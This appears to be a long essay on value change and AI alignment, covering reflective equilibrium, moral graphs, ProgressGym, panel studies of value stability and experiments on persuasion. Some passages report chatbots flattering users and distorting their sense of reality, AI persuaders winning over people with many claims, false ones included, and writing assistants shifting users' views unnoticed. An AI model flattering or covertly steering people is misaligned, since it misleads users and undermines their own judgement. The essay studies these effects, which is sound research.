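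Donald Bruckner argues in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth acting on, and that the person's own appraisal determines which ones are. If Ines thinks clearly about why she gave up surgery and still prefers botany, she has reason to pursue it. It would also be insulting to tell her that her life's work doesn't reflect what she really wants.

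Nussbaum and Bruckner can both be right about Ines. Her preference for botany can be a good guide to how she should live now without being any evidence that the admission rule does no harm. Suppose she once gave a medical career a weight of 0.6 and now gives it 0.1, and the rule scores -1 on this value and 0 on everything else. By her own values, the rule's score has risen from -0.6 to -0.1, and the rule itself caused the whole increase. A designer could use her present values to decide what to offer her, but use her earlier weights to score the rule.

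### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described the best-known form of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgements, which people make confidently and when they are not upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until the two fit together. Rawls called this result reflective equilibrium.

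In "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979), Norman Daniels added background theories to reflective equilibrium, for example about how people think or how societies work. These theories need some independent support, so that they don't merely restate the judgements they are supposed to back up.

Tom can easily fit his judgements about his friends to the principle that exceptional people owe others less, and this would put him in narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium, Daniels's addition, also requires him to consider that training on human feedback can encourage chatbots to flatter people, as Sharma and colleagues point out. That gives him a reason to doubt the judgement he started from.

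But if Tom reflects with the same chatbot's help, he may never get that far. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the patterns of serious reality distortion they identified got worse as the conversation went on.

Reflection also can't guarantee a good result for someone with bad starting points. A slaveholder who sincerely believed that some people were born to serve could reach an equilibrium, and neither Rawls nor Daniels promises that everyone will reach the same one.

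*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends Daniels's method to language model developers, with particular attention to Anthropic, which trains its models on a written set of principles. The method would help them revise such principles over time and justify the revisions. Much would still depend on whose considered judgements developers included.

### Letting an AI do the reflecting

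In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very capable AI should work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agree. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition".

Extrapolation would probably handle Clara's case correctly, because she would have opposed the marriage bar sooner if she had known more. It would also discount Ines's low opinion of surgery, since a better-informed Ines would see where that opinion came from. But Tom's case is a problem, because the person he now wishes to be is the one the chatbot described to him. The outcome could depend on whether the system starts from today's Tom or from the Tom of a year ago, so extrapolation still requires choosing a starting date.

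In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) find it unclear how an AI should carry out the extrapolation. They also object that the extrapolation treats people as black boxes and relies on a target that nobody can inspect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align each AI system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of looking for the right preferences. Everyone with a stake would negotiate these standards. A standard against flattery would protect Tom even if he never regretted anything, and nobody would have to decide whether his new outlook was an improvement.

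But negotiators bring their own values. In Clara's country, they might have agreed that a good careers adviser steers women away from medicine.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues try to build moral learning into the target. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, after learning to choose by it, they no longer need the other. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. In a moral graph, each arrow points from one value to another that people judge wiser in some context.

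Their 2024 trial involved 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a question from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and wrote up each interview as a value. It then made up stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. An arrow went into the graph if a majority said yes.

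The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a method originally for ranking web pages. A value gains from the votes for it and from the votes for the values it beat. In 60 interviews, women said they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common value among them was "informed autonomy". As votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly under a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts. This evidence is thin because it concerns one value and one question.

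Clara's change fits the definition of wisdom because her new value, treating every worker fairly, covers what mattered about her old one, protecting families. But GPT-4 could write an equally good story about Ines, who discovers that peace of mind matters more than ambition, or about Tom, who learns to trust his own judgement instead of pleasing his friends. Klingefjord and colleagues had the model write stories that made each value change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they recognise that a convincing story might sway people.

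Writing a story for each direction would show how much of the agreement comes from the storytelling. The graph had only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the last, but this is weak evidence of agreement if participants saw most pairs of values in only one direction.

### Nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for moral learning in history. They worry that AI systems trained on present-day values will entrench present-day mistakes, just as a system trained in an age of slavery would have defended slavery.

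Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from between 1221 and 2022, almost all of it in English. For each of nine centuries, they used that century's text to train a small and a large version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The 18 models represent the people of their time. To measure a model's values, they asked it 5,104 moral questions and condensed the answers into 19 numbers.

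ProgressGym sets three challenges for AI systems. In PG-Follow, a system has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In PG-Predict, it has to come close to the values of later centuries before it has data on them. In PG-Coevolve, the system's output also trains the model that stands in for people, so the system can speed up changes in values or hold them back.

The simplest approach is to retrain the system each century on the latest preferences. Qiu and colleagues compared this with extrapolation, which continues past trends. If the weight on equality had risen from 0.40 to 0.45 in a century, second-order extrapolation two centuries ahead would train the system on a weight of 0.55.

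They combined each approach with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict what people prefer, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no such model. The table shows the better of two variants when they ran both. Higher scores are better.

| Challenge and training method | Latest preferences | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
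|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow, RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| PG-Follow, DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| PG-Predict, RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| PG-Predict, DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| PG-Coevolve, RLHF | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
| PG-Coevolve, DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF in the first two challenges. DPO scored higher than RLHF in both, and with DPO, the systems that just followed the latest preferences did best, even at prediction.

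Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive, and there is another reason for caution. Taken literally, their formula for first-order extrapolation repeats the latest preferences, so the first two columns of scores should be the same apart from chance, but with RLHF they differ widely. Unless the program differs from the formula, unstable training could explain many of the other differences too.

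The models are also weak stand-ins for historical people. Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Even the thirteenth-century model started from Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on modern text.

A better set of models wouldn't solve the main problem, which is how PG-Predict measures progress:

$$U=\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\max_{k\ge m}\big\langle\phi(\hat s_k),\,\phi(\theta_n)\big\rangle$$

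Here $\phi(\theta_n)$ is the set of 19 numbers for the AI system in century $n$, $\phi(\hat s_k)$ is the set for the people in century $k$, and the angle brackets stand for how similar the two sets are. For each century $m$, the system gets credit for its closest match in that century or any later one. A system that matches the last century gets full credit for every century, while one that matches an early century gets full credit only for the centuries up to and including that one.

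Under this formula, the only standard of progress is the date. If people became crueller from one century to the next, a system that anticipated the cruelty would score well. If flattering chatbots gave everybody Tom's outlook, that outlook would count as progress. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumptions about the direction of progress, so it can't distinguish learning from any other change.

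More recent work has tried to separate the sources of value change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord, Zhi-Xuan and others, 2025) calls for "thick" models of value that distinguish lasting values from passing preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies changes in people's views on who should receive a donated kidney. Some participants came to consider fewer factors, while others changed their answers more or less at random, perhaps because of the time of day or how much attention they were paying.

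An AI system should ignore random changes, and they don't require any of the five tests. A designer therefore has to check whether someone's values changed at all before asking whether the person learned anything.

### No neutral standpoint

Sceptics doubt that anyone can call a change in values learning without already favouring the new values. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, thinks the evidence supports him, and a defender of the marriage bar would say that the colleague had manipulated Clara's feelings with a few sad cases.

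Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive objective, but they are cautiously optimistic about building acceptable AI assistants because people manage to help one another without a theory of which of a person's selves has authority.

Klingefjord and colleagues answer the sceptic with an idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor. We can show that a new view is better than the old one, without an ultimate standard, if the change corrected an error or an omission. Clara can explain that she used to support the bar because she had never met anyone it had harmed. But Bob can just as easily say that he used to trust the newspapers because he was naive, so someone still has to check the facts.

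The three cases differ in a way that doesn't depend on whether the marriage bar is unjust. If the dismissed women had been comfortable and content, Clara would probably have kept her old view. The chatbot would have praised Tom whatever he said, and Ines would have lost interest in any career closed to her. Tom and Ines would have changed whether or not their new values were better, so the change is no evidence for those values.

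A sceptic can accept most of this, although it still takes a judgement about what is relevant. Someone who thinks the women's hardship has nothing to do with whether the bar is fair won't see why Clara's view should depend on it. It also doesn't follow that the old values were right, since Tom may have owed his friends less than he used to think.

Whoever applies these tests gains some power over whose values count. A government could attribute growing opposition to a tax to manipulation and growing support for it to learning, especially if the same office wrote the tax and calculates its score. Liscio and colleagues hold that people must be able to dispute what a system infers about their values. If so, people have at least as strong a claim to dispute a finding that their values shouldn't count.

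## How stable people's values are

Updating scores, modelling influence and distinguishing learning from manipulation are worthwhile only if people's values change noticeably while a norm or an AI system is in use. In the two-norm example, norm B overtakes norm A once the average weight on equality rises from 0.40 to about 0.45. For decades, psychologists have given the same people the same values questionnaires more than once. This provides a fair amount of evidence on how much values change, although questionnaires don't measure value weights directly.

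### What a value survey measures

Most of these questionnaires build on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values serve similar motives and opposite ones conflict. Universalism, which covers equality, peace and the protection of nature, lies opposite power.

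In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 items as guiding principles in their lives, from -1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). In a simpler version, they read descriptions of people, such as someone who wants everyone to have equal opportunities, and answer "How much like you is this person?" for each. In other surveys, people pick the most and least important items from short lists.

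People tend to rate nearly every value as important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who averages 5 and gives equality a 6 gets a score of 1 for equality. These scores show relative priorities, so one can rise only if others fall, as with weights that sum to 1.

A group's average score on a value and the ranking of its members can change independently. Suppose three residents score 1, 2 and 3 on equality. If they later score 2, 3 and 4, the average has risen by a full point, but everyone has kept their place in the order. The correlation between earlier and later scores, called rank-order stability, is 1. If they later score 3, 2 and 1 instead, the average is the same, but the correlation is -1. Researchers also measure profile stability, which is how consistently one person ranks their values over time.

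If a council scores a tax using the average weights its residents give to different values, it needs to know how those averages change, since opposite changes in individual residents' weights cancel out. An AI assistant that serves one person needs to know how that person's own weights change.

### Following the same people

Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 19 publications on 25 samples of adults. They found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing events. Average changes were small and rarely matched what theory predicted.

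The individual studies vary a lot in length and participants. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four fairly short studies of pupils, students and adults. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed people in their twenties for eight years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Australians twice. The longest study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), used seven surveys of a Dutch panel between 2008 and 2020.

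| Study | People | Time between surveys | Correlation of earlier and later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 811 secondary-school pupils | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.42 to 0.75, average 0.55 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 young adults | 4 years | Average 0.69, then 0.77 |
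| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over | 12 years | 0.38 to 0.48, average 0.44 |

The correlations don't consistently fall as the gap gets longer. The young adults' values look more stable over four years than the Australians' do over two, although values are supposed to become more stable with age. Part of the difference is probably because the studies used different questionnaires.

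Within a single study, age does seem to matter. Among the Dutch, the average correlation over twelve years was 0.34 for Millennials, who were 16 to 28 at the start, and 0.47 for baby boomers. The order of each person's own values, or value profile, was also less stable among Millennials, with an average correlation of 0.48 compared with 0.64 for boomers. These profile correlations overstate individual stability, because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles would look alike. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, profile stability was 0.66 overall but only 0.45 for the part that distinguished one teenager from another.

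Life events may affect how much people's values change more than age does. In Bardi and colleagues' small adult sample, people who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed their values more (a correlation of 0.25). Age was more weakly correlated with change (-0.15).

Lake and colleagues found that people's values are more stable the more they care about them. For the value of controlling resources, the correlation over two years was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 around the 20th. Benevolence and security didn't follow this pattern. If the pattern also holds for weights, a designer can rely more on an old measurement of what somebody cares about most than on an old measurement of their other values.

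In all four studies by Bardi and colleagues, when one value became more important to someone, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise slightly and its opposites tended to fall. Subtracting the average forces some values to fall when others rise, but it doesn't explain why the opposite values are the ones that fall. When the weight on equality rises, a designer should therefore check whether the weight on wealth or status is falling, which would change the score further.

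### How much of the change lasts

People's values may change less than a correlation of 0.44 suggests. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation was 0.53 after one year and still 0.53 after three. If values were drifting steadily, it should have fallen further by the third year. Most of the mismatch between answers appears within a year and then hardly grows, as one would expect if it came from careless answers, vague questions and passing moods.

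A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose the correlation after $t$ years is

$$r_t = R\,s^t$$

where $R$ is how reliably the questionnaire captures someone's lasting values and $s$ is how well those values carry over from one year to the next. A one-year correlation of 0.53 and a twelve-year correlation of 0.44 give an $R$ of about 0.54 and an $s$ of about 0.98. The lasting part of people's values would then correlate at about 0.8 over twelve years. That is much more stable than the raw figure, but it still leaves room for many people to change their priorities.

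Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel but kept people who had missed some surveys, which gave them 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. They report that about half of the variation in scores is within individuals and treat this as change in values, but that half also includes measurement error. Differences in people's steady trends explained only 1% to 2.4% of the variation in their model, so most of the variation within individuals must be short-lived swings or noise.

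The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). If people actively update their views, their answer in a third survey should be closer to their second answer than to their first. If their answers vary around settled dispositions, the first answer should predict the third about as well as the second does. On 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, the results fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues. Most of the questions were about attitudes and behaviour, which people may change more readily than their values.

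Researchers can also measure noise directly by asking people the same questions again before their values could have changed. The paper *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* does this with life values, repeating the questions within minutes.

Some short-lived changes in people's values are real. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* reports that power and hedonism became more important to astronauts during their missions and then less so, while benevolence dipped and recovered. Bardi and colleagues describe a study in which security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level.

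Panels may also make people's values look more stable than they are, because some members drop out. Leijen and colleagues could use only 24% of the people who had answered in 2008, and Lake and colleagues kept 39% of their participants. In both studies, those who stayed were older. People whose lives are in upheaval are probably harder to keep in a panel, and their values may be changing the most.

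### Averages, generations and countries

Average scores on values change slowly. In Smallenbroek and Stanciu's analysis, universalism rose faster than any other value, by 0.021 standard deviations a year (the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). Over eleven years that adds up to 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the original distribution to about the 59th percentile.

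Young adults' values changed faster. Leijen and colleagues estimate that the importance placed on stimulation, on a scale of 1 to 7, fell by about 0.55 points in twelve years among Millennial women without a degree and by about 0.17 among comparable baby boomers. However, the sample included only 106 Millennials.

The direction of change is less certain than its size. Leijen and colleagues found that achievement stayed steady in every generation and self-direction rose in three of the four. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that achievement fell and self-direction showed no significant average change. The studies used different samples and models. They also assigned questionnaire items to values differently, which can affect the measured trends. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" towards self-direction and "wisdom" towards universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu did the reverse.

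The two papers also disagree about what a third study found. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and called their value priorities "highly stable". Leijen and colleagues say the study found that participants came to care more about security, tradition and conformity, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu say it found that they came to care less.

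A society's average can also shift because one generation replaces another. In 2008, the oldest Dutch generation scored 0.08 on hedonism and Millennials scored 0.60. Leijen and colleagues found no change within any generation over the next twelve years. They conclude that differences between adults of different ages are mainly generational, but caution that this might not hold in other countries. Separating the effects of age and generation always requires a further assumption, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth.

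Generational replacement changes a population's average values slowly, but it is hard to stop. If 1.5% of adults were replaced each year by people who scored 0.5 higher on hedonism, the average score would rise by less than 0.1 in a decade. Someone designing a tax meant to last fifty years would need to account for this shift, though it could be ignored in an assistant that served one person.

Over longer periods and across countries, the changes are larger. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' values grew further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, though neighbouring countries became more alike. A single fixed set of weights for a system used worldwide would have become less representative over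 those four decades, even if it had started as a perfect average. The survey draws new samples each time, so it can't show how much of the change came from individuals changing their minds.

### Changes of meaning

All of this concerns how important values are to people. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change in a value's importance, which shows in how people rate or rank it on a questionnaire. By that definition, grounding drift isn't value change.

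The questionnaires may even hide changes in people's values. The Schwartz Value Survey defines equality as "equal opportunity for all". Someone whose idea of equality has changed from equal opportunity to equal income could give the same rating every time, because the survey still defines it as equal opportunity.

Researchers check whether the items that measure a value are still statistically related to one another. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that they were, from one survey to the next, for values measured by at least three items. This check would probably reveal a change that affected only one item. It could miss a change in what people would accept as an example of equality, because the survey includes no examples.

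Attitudes to particular cases can change much faster than value scores. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who want the law to recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to around 70% in the early 2020s. Generational replacement explains some of the rise. Of the people who changed their minds, some may have come to give equality more weight, and others may have always cared about it as much but only later thought that it applied to marriage. In both cases, a measure that graded states by the marriage laws of 1996 would be badly out of date.

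Researchers also study value change through texts. Bardi and colleagues mention a count of value words in American newspapers, in which words about security appeared more often at the beginning of the Second World War and during the Cold War. *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin, 2022) uses topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together, to trace how often texts about a technology discuss a value. Both methods track how prominent a value is in texts. Newspapers may write more about security because of a war, whether or not their readers' priorities have changed.

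Meaning is harder to trace, but Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) show one way in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. They train a model on each decade's texts to give every word a position based on the words around it, then measure how far a word moves between decades. "Broadcast" moved from sowing seed to transmitting programmes. One could do the same for "privacy". But if its neighbours changed from "letters" and "doors" to "data" and "passwords", people might still mean the same thing by it and have new things to keep private. One can't tell that apart from grounding drift using word positions, or learn from them how anyone would grade a particular hospital or tax.

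Simulations can explore how values might change, but without data on real people they can't show whether a change takes ten years or a hundred. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, build an artificial society whose members use values to deal with moral problems and can develop new values when the old ones no longer help. Such a model can show that a theory of value change would produce a certain pattern.

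### Measured against the two norms

To compare these findings with the two-norm example, suppose again that individual weights on equality have a standard deviation of 0.20, and that the average weight rises as fast as universalism did among Dutch adults. It would rise by 0.0042 a year, less than half as fast as in the earlier example of the town that surveys its residents. Starting from an average weight of 0.40, the ranking would flip after about 13 years. If half of the variation in the survey scores is noise, people's real differences are smaller, so the same drift is larger relative to them and the ranking would flip after about 9 years.

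| Average weight on equality at the start | Years until norm B overtakes norm A |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 61 |
| 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.44 | 3 to 4 |

Individuals' weights are much less predictable than the town's average. If lasting values correlate at 0.8 over twelve years, a typical person's weight moves by about 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 needed to switch norms. If weights follow a bell curve centred on 0.40, roughly one in three of the people who started at 0.40 would end up above 0.45 and favour norm B, even though the town's average did not change.

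A fixed value system is a reasonable approximation for a town's average values over a few years, unless the town starts close to the flip. It is much riskier for one person over a decade, particularly if that person is young.

This comparison is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because survey scores are not value weights. A weight in an alignment score expresses how much of one thing a person would give up for another, such as income for a smaller gap between rich and poor. We can't work that out from someone's ratings of 6 for equality and 4 for wealth. Unlike these weights, the scores can also be negative. Universalism combines equality with peace and other things, so it could rise while equality stayed the same. The panels that supplied these figures had all finished by 2020, before conversational AI systems came into wide use.

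To settle the question, researchers would ask a panel about trade-offs instead of general importance, for example how much growth in average income people would give up to narrow the gap by a certain amount. They would need at least three rounds to apply Kiley and Vaisey's test, and they would ask some people the same questions again within weeks to measure the noise. Because a panel follows the same people, it can detect a given change in the average with roughly half as many people as separate surveys would need, if the correlation between rounds is about 0.5. Researchers would have to recruit young adults and newcomers regularly, and make a special effort to keep people who move house or lose their jobs.

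To detect grounding drift, researchers running the panel would show people the same concrete situations every time. For instance, they could ask which of the two taxes from the earlier example is more equal, the one that leaves two people with 20 and 30 or the one that leaves them with 4 and 8. If many people changed their answer while the weight they gave equality stayed the same, that would be grounding drift.

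## Whether norms and AI systems change the values they are judged by

Panel surveys measure how much people's values change, but they don't identify the cause. To find out whether a norm or an AI system changed them, researchers have to compare people who lived under the norm or used the system with similar people who didn't. Many studies make this comparison, but very few of them measure values. Most measure behavior, beliefs, attitudes toward one policy, or perceived norms (what people think others approve of). All of these can change while the weight someone gives to a value such as equality stays the same.

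### Fines for late parents

At ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, parents often arrived late, and a teacher had to stay behind with their children. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini tested whether a fine would reduce lateness. They first counted the late parents for four weeks. For the next twelve weeks, six centres charged parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child. The number of late parents at these centres almost doubled, and it didn't fall after the fine ended.

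This behavioural result has at least two explanations. One is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, so they no longer felt they owed it to her to be punctual. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, call this explanation intuitively powerful. Another, which Gneezy and Rustichini discuss, is that a penalty gives people information. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late. Afterwards they knew it would cost them 10 shekels. In that case their beliefs changed, but they may have cared about the teacher as much as before.

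Parents kept coming late after the fine ended, which fits both explanations because they would still have remembered the price. The data don't show which explanation is correct either. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) explain in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that the first study had only weekly averages for each centre. It therefore can't show whether punctual parents began to come late or the usual latecomers did so more often.

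How a fine is introduced may matter as much as the fine itself. A French city that fined late parents got the opposite result after a year. It had involved parents in the planning, justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, and based the amount on parents' income and how late they were. It could exclude a child as a last resort. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell which of them changed the result.

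Economists call it crowding out when an incentive weakens people's moral or social motives, and crowding in when it strengthens them. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed fifty experiments and found that both happen, though crowding in seems less common. The paper describes four ways an incentive can crowd out other motives. The incentive can reveal something about the person who introduced it, suggest what kind of behaviour is appropriate, make people feel controlled, or affect how they learn new preferences. Only the last has to involve a change in what people want, since the other three can be reactions to a situation that end when the situation does.

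Samuel Bowles had made a broader claim about that fourth way in "Endogenous Preferences" (1998), arguing that markets and other economic institutions influence how people's values develop. In the two-norm example, this happens when people under norm A get used to competing. The claim is plausible, but a short experiment can't test it well. Showing that an incentive changes how people behave that afternoon is weak evidence about how twenty years under the same incentive would affect their values.

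Even if nobody's values change and an alignment score uses the right ones, the score can favour the wrong norm if the designer fails to predict crowding out. A designer who simulated the Haifa fine with agents who avoid costs would have predicted fewer late parents, and would have scored the fine on paths that never happened. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that anyone evaluating a policy has to account for crowding effects when predicting what people will do.

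### A court ruling and public opinion

In June 2015, the United States Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied how the ruling affected people's own opinions and their idea of what other Americans thought.

ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes an experiment that researchers ran before the decision. More than 1,600 people read different versions of an article about the case. Those who read that the Court would probably rule in favour of gay marriage thought that other people were more supportive of it, and they became more supportive themselves.

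The real ruling changed only the first. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. After the decision, people thought that support among other Americans had grown. Their own opinions didn't change, as members of the research group report in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*

This null result is informative because the sample was fairly large and the ruling was very prominent. But the last survey took place only four weeks after the decision, and a law that changes people's minds through new weddings, neighbours and habits would need much longer to have an effect.

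Another study looked at a longer period. Before the federal ruling, 35 states and Washington, D.C., had legalised same-sex marriage at different times over eleven years, so researchers could compare trends in anti-gay bias before and after each change. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a sharper decline in bias in states that passed legislation locally. In the other 15 states, bias had also been falling but rose after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, told Inverse that people there may have felt the ruling threatened their values, and that he suspects the backlash has since faded.

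The states that legislated early may have been ones where attitudes were about to change faster anyway, although the different dates make this less of a problem than it would be in a single before-and-after comparison. If the result is right, the same rule moved attitudes in opposite directions depending on who imposed it. In the two-norm example, a norm's effect on the weight of equality depended only on its content. A realistic model would also have to include how the norm came into force, and the formulas for alignment scores have no term for that.

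These studies measured attitudes and perceived norms. If a designer had asked residents in March and July 2015 what their community valued, the answers would have changed, although the residents' own opinions stayed the same on average.

### Arguing with a machine

Evidence on AI systems is newer and comes mostly from randomized experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a human or an AI, and rate it again. Participants didn't know which they were talking to, and discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much their agreement changed compared with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

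| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. This experiment measured behaviour, though giving away pennies costs people very little.

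In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. Of those who had discussed a policy, 2,782 answered, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it came much later than earlier ones on AI persuasion, which took place after one or two months.

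One conversation with an AI can therefore affect someone's view of a policy for months, though only slightly. Whether the conversation affects their values is less clear. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and human-length messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This suggests the AI mainly changed what people believed a policy would do. Someone who learns that a tax narrows the income gap more than they had thought can support it more strongly without giving equality any more weight.

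An AI can also influence attitudes without arguing with anyone. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to an attitude survey afterwards leaned towards that side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes later research in which most participants didn't notice such an influence and warnings failed to reduce it. Writing with the assistant also changed attitudes more than reading the same suggestions as fixed text.

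### Moral judgements over two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring changes in values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, although they measured moral judgements of particular cases rather than, as the title implies, values themselves. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four of the acts, and for the other four it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

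The chatbot argued for leniency when someone first rated an act above 5, and for strictness when they rated it below 5. Average ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the change lasted among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later.

| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

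Teng and colleagues suggest that the effects even grew over time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

A more serious worry is regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating, perhaps because of a passing mood, tend to give a lower one next time, and the reverse is true of unusually low ratings. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, people's answers would have moved somewhat in those directions even if it had said nothing. The flat average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because it mixes high and low ratings, whose movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses do rule it out, but repeating the experiment with the direction of the push chosen at random would be more convincing.

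The conversations also had only a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. If the conversations had changed a general value, such as fairness, one might expect both judgements to change together.

### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues measured values themselves, using a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Everyone read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice for the person in each. One was about whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered 19 of the questionnaire's items.

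The groups differed only in the second round. Three of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers had instructed the AI to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or promote any values. The fourth group read a fixed text, written by the same three models, which set out the considerations in the dilemma.

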